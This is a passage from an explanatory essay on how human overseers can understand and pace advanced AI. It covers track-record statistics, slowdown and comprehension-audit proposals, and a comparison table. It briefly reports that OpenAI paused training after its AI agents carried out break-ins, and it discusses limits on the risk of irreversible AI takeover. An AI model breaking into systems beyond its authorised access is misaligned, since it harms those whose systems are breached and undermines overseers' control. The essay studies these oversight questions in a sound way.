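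A track record is the accumulated result of many such tests. It can justify trusting a system with frequent decisions that resemble past ones, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters. If a system has made n decisions without a disaster, the highest disaster rate consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. Suppose a hospital's AI has chosen drug doses for 1,000 patients without killing anyone. The true death rate could still be 0.3%, or 300 deaths in the next 100,000 patients. This calculation assumes that those patients resemble the first 1,000 and that nobody has replaced the AI with a newer version.

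Aviation shows how impractical it can be to prove safety from a track record alone. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the American aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Showing that an aircraft meets this standard from its record alone would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or 34 years with ten thousand aircraft flying day and night. Engineers therefore have to make the case partly from how the aircraft works, which requires somebody to understand it.

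AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, makes the same point about AI, that judging by results doesn't work if a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable. Overseers can sometimes make a decision less final, for example by giving a new drug to 20 patients before 20,000. They can't do this with a decision that takes effect everywhere at once, such as releasing an organism that spreads by itself. Small trials also don't help when the harm takes decades to appear.

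### Slowing down to the pace of learning

Slower AI development would leave overseers with less to learn each year, and people can learn some unfamiliar ideas if they have enough time. Mathematicians may need years to digest a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Teece found that hurrying a technology transfer raised its cost, particularly for the newest technologies. Chan and colleagues note that understanding the effects of a new technology and responding to them already takes years.

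Some people at leading AI companies now support slowing AI development or preparing to do so. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) lists five of them in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, including a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. These proposals are mainly meant to prevent disasters, and people could use the extra time for many things besides improving human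 understanding.

AI Futures Project suggests, among other things, that companies be allowed to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. People would then have nine months to study each model before it helped build its successors. That is a useful period for an engineer with the right background, but much less than the five years a new weapons designer needed to become useful.

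A delay alone also doesn't solve the problem of how much there is to learn. Suppose AI systems produce 300 important results a month and people can learn 100, so the backlog grows by 200 a month. During a three-month pause, people work through 300 results, but afterward the backlog grows as fast as before. It stops growing only if AI systems produce fewer results or people learn faster.

Letting the AI keep producing results and delaying only their use would sacrifice less. For example, a company could hold back a new method of training AI until somebody can explain it. Comprehension audits would enforce this delay. Bodkin and colleagues point out that other pacing proposals depend on tests of the AI's abilities, limits on computing power or fixed delays, none of which require evidence that people understand the work. With audits, a team that learned faster could release its work sooner.

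A general slowdown could do great harm. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, each year of delay would cause many deaths. But people could keep using existing models while the development of new ones slowed. Another of AI Futures Project's options would reserve 70% of a company's computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.

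Competition makes a slowdown hard to sustain. In the "prisoner's dilemma" that Axios describes, every company might be willing to slow down if the others did, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. The same applies to countries. AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. That would reduce the problem, but Chinese companies also do their own research.

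Nobody has tested whether a slowdown improves overseers' understanding. OpenAI paused its own training after its agents' break-ins, according to Axios, but it was responding to a security breach. People might spend the extra time on something else.

AI Futures Project warns that a fixed limit on computing power would gain most of its time while systems were still relatively weak, when people would need it less. It would prefer to limit each company's risk, as estimated in advance by outside experts. Its example is an average limit of about 1% a month on the chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which adds up to roughly 30% for three companies over a year. The experts would have to understand the systems well enough to tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk, so the proposal requires understanding that a slowdown is meant to give people time to acquire.

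### The proposals side by side

A company could combine these proposals. For example, it could use audits to find which ideas its staff are missing, and a delay to give staff time to learn them while it relies on outcome tests for routine decisions.

| Proposal | Concepts the overseer needs | Evidence so far | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach the missing concepts | Enough related ideas to learn the new one | New words steer models, but no one has tested them on human learners; AI tutors help with school subjects | People learn a name or a misleading explanation instead of the concept |
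| Require a minimum of comprehension | Those needed to explain the work and find its faults | No trials of comprehension audits | Tests can reveal a gap but can't fill it, and the examiners may have the same gap |
| Check without understanding | Those needed to define success and recognise harm | Strong for formal proofs; good for frequent decisions with quick results | Rare, delayed or irreversible harm, and requirements that people forgot to state |
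| Slow down | Those that people can learn in the time gained | No test of its effect on understanding | Delayed benefits, competitors who don't slow down, and time that people don't use for learning |
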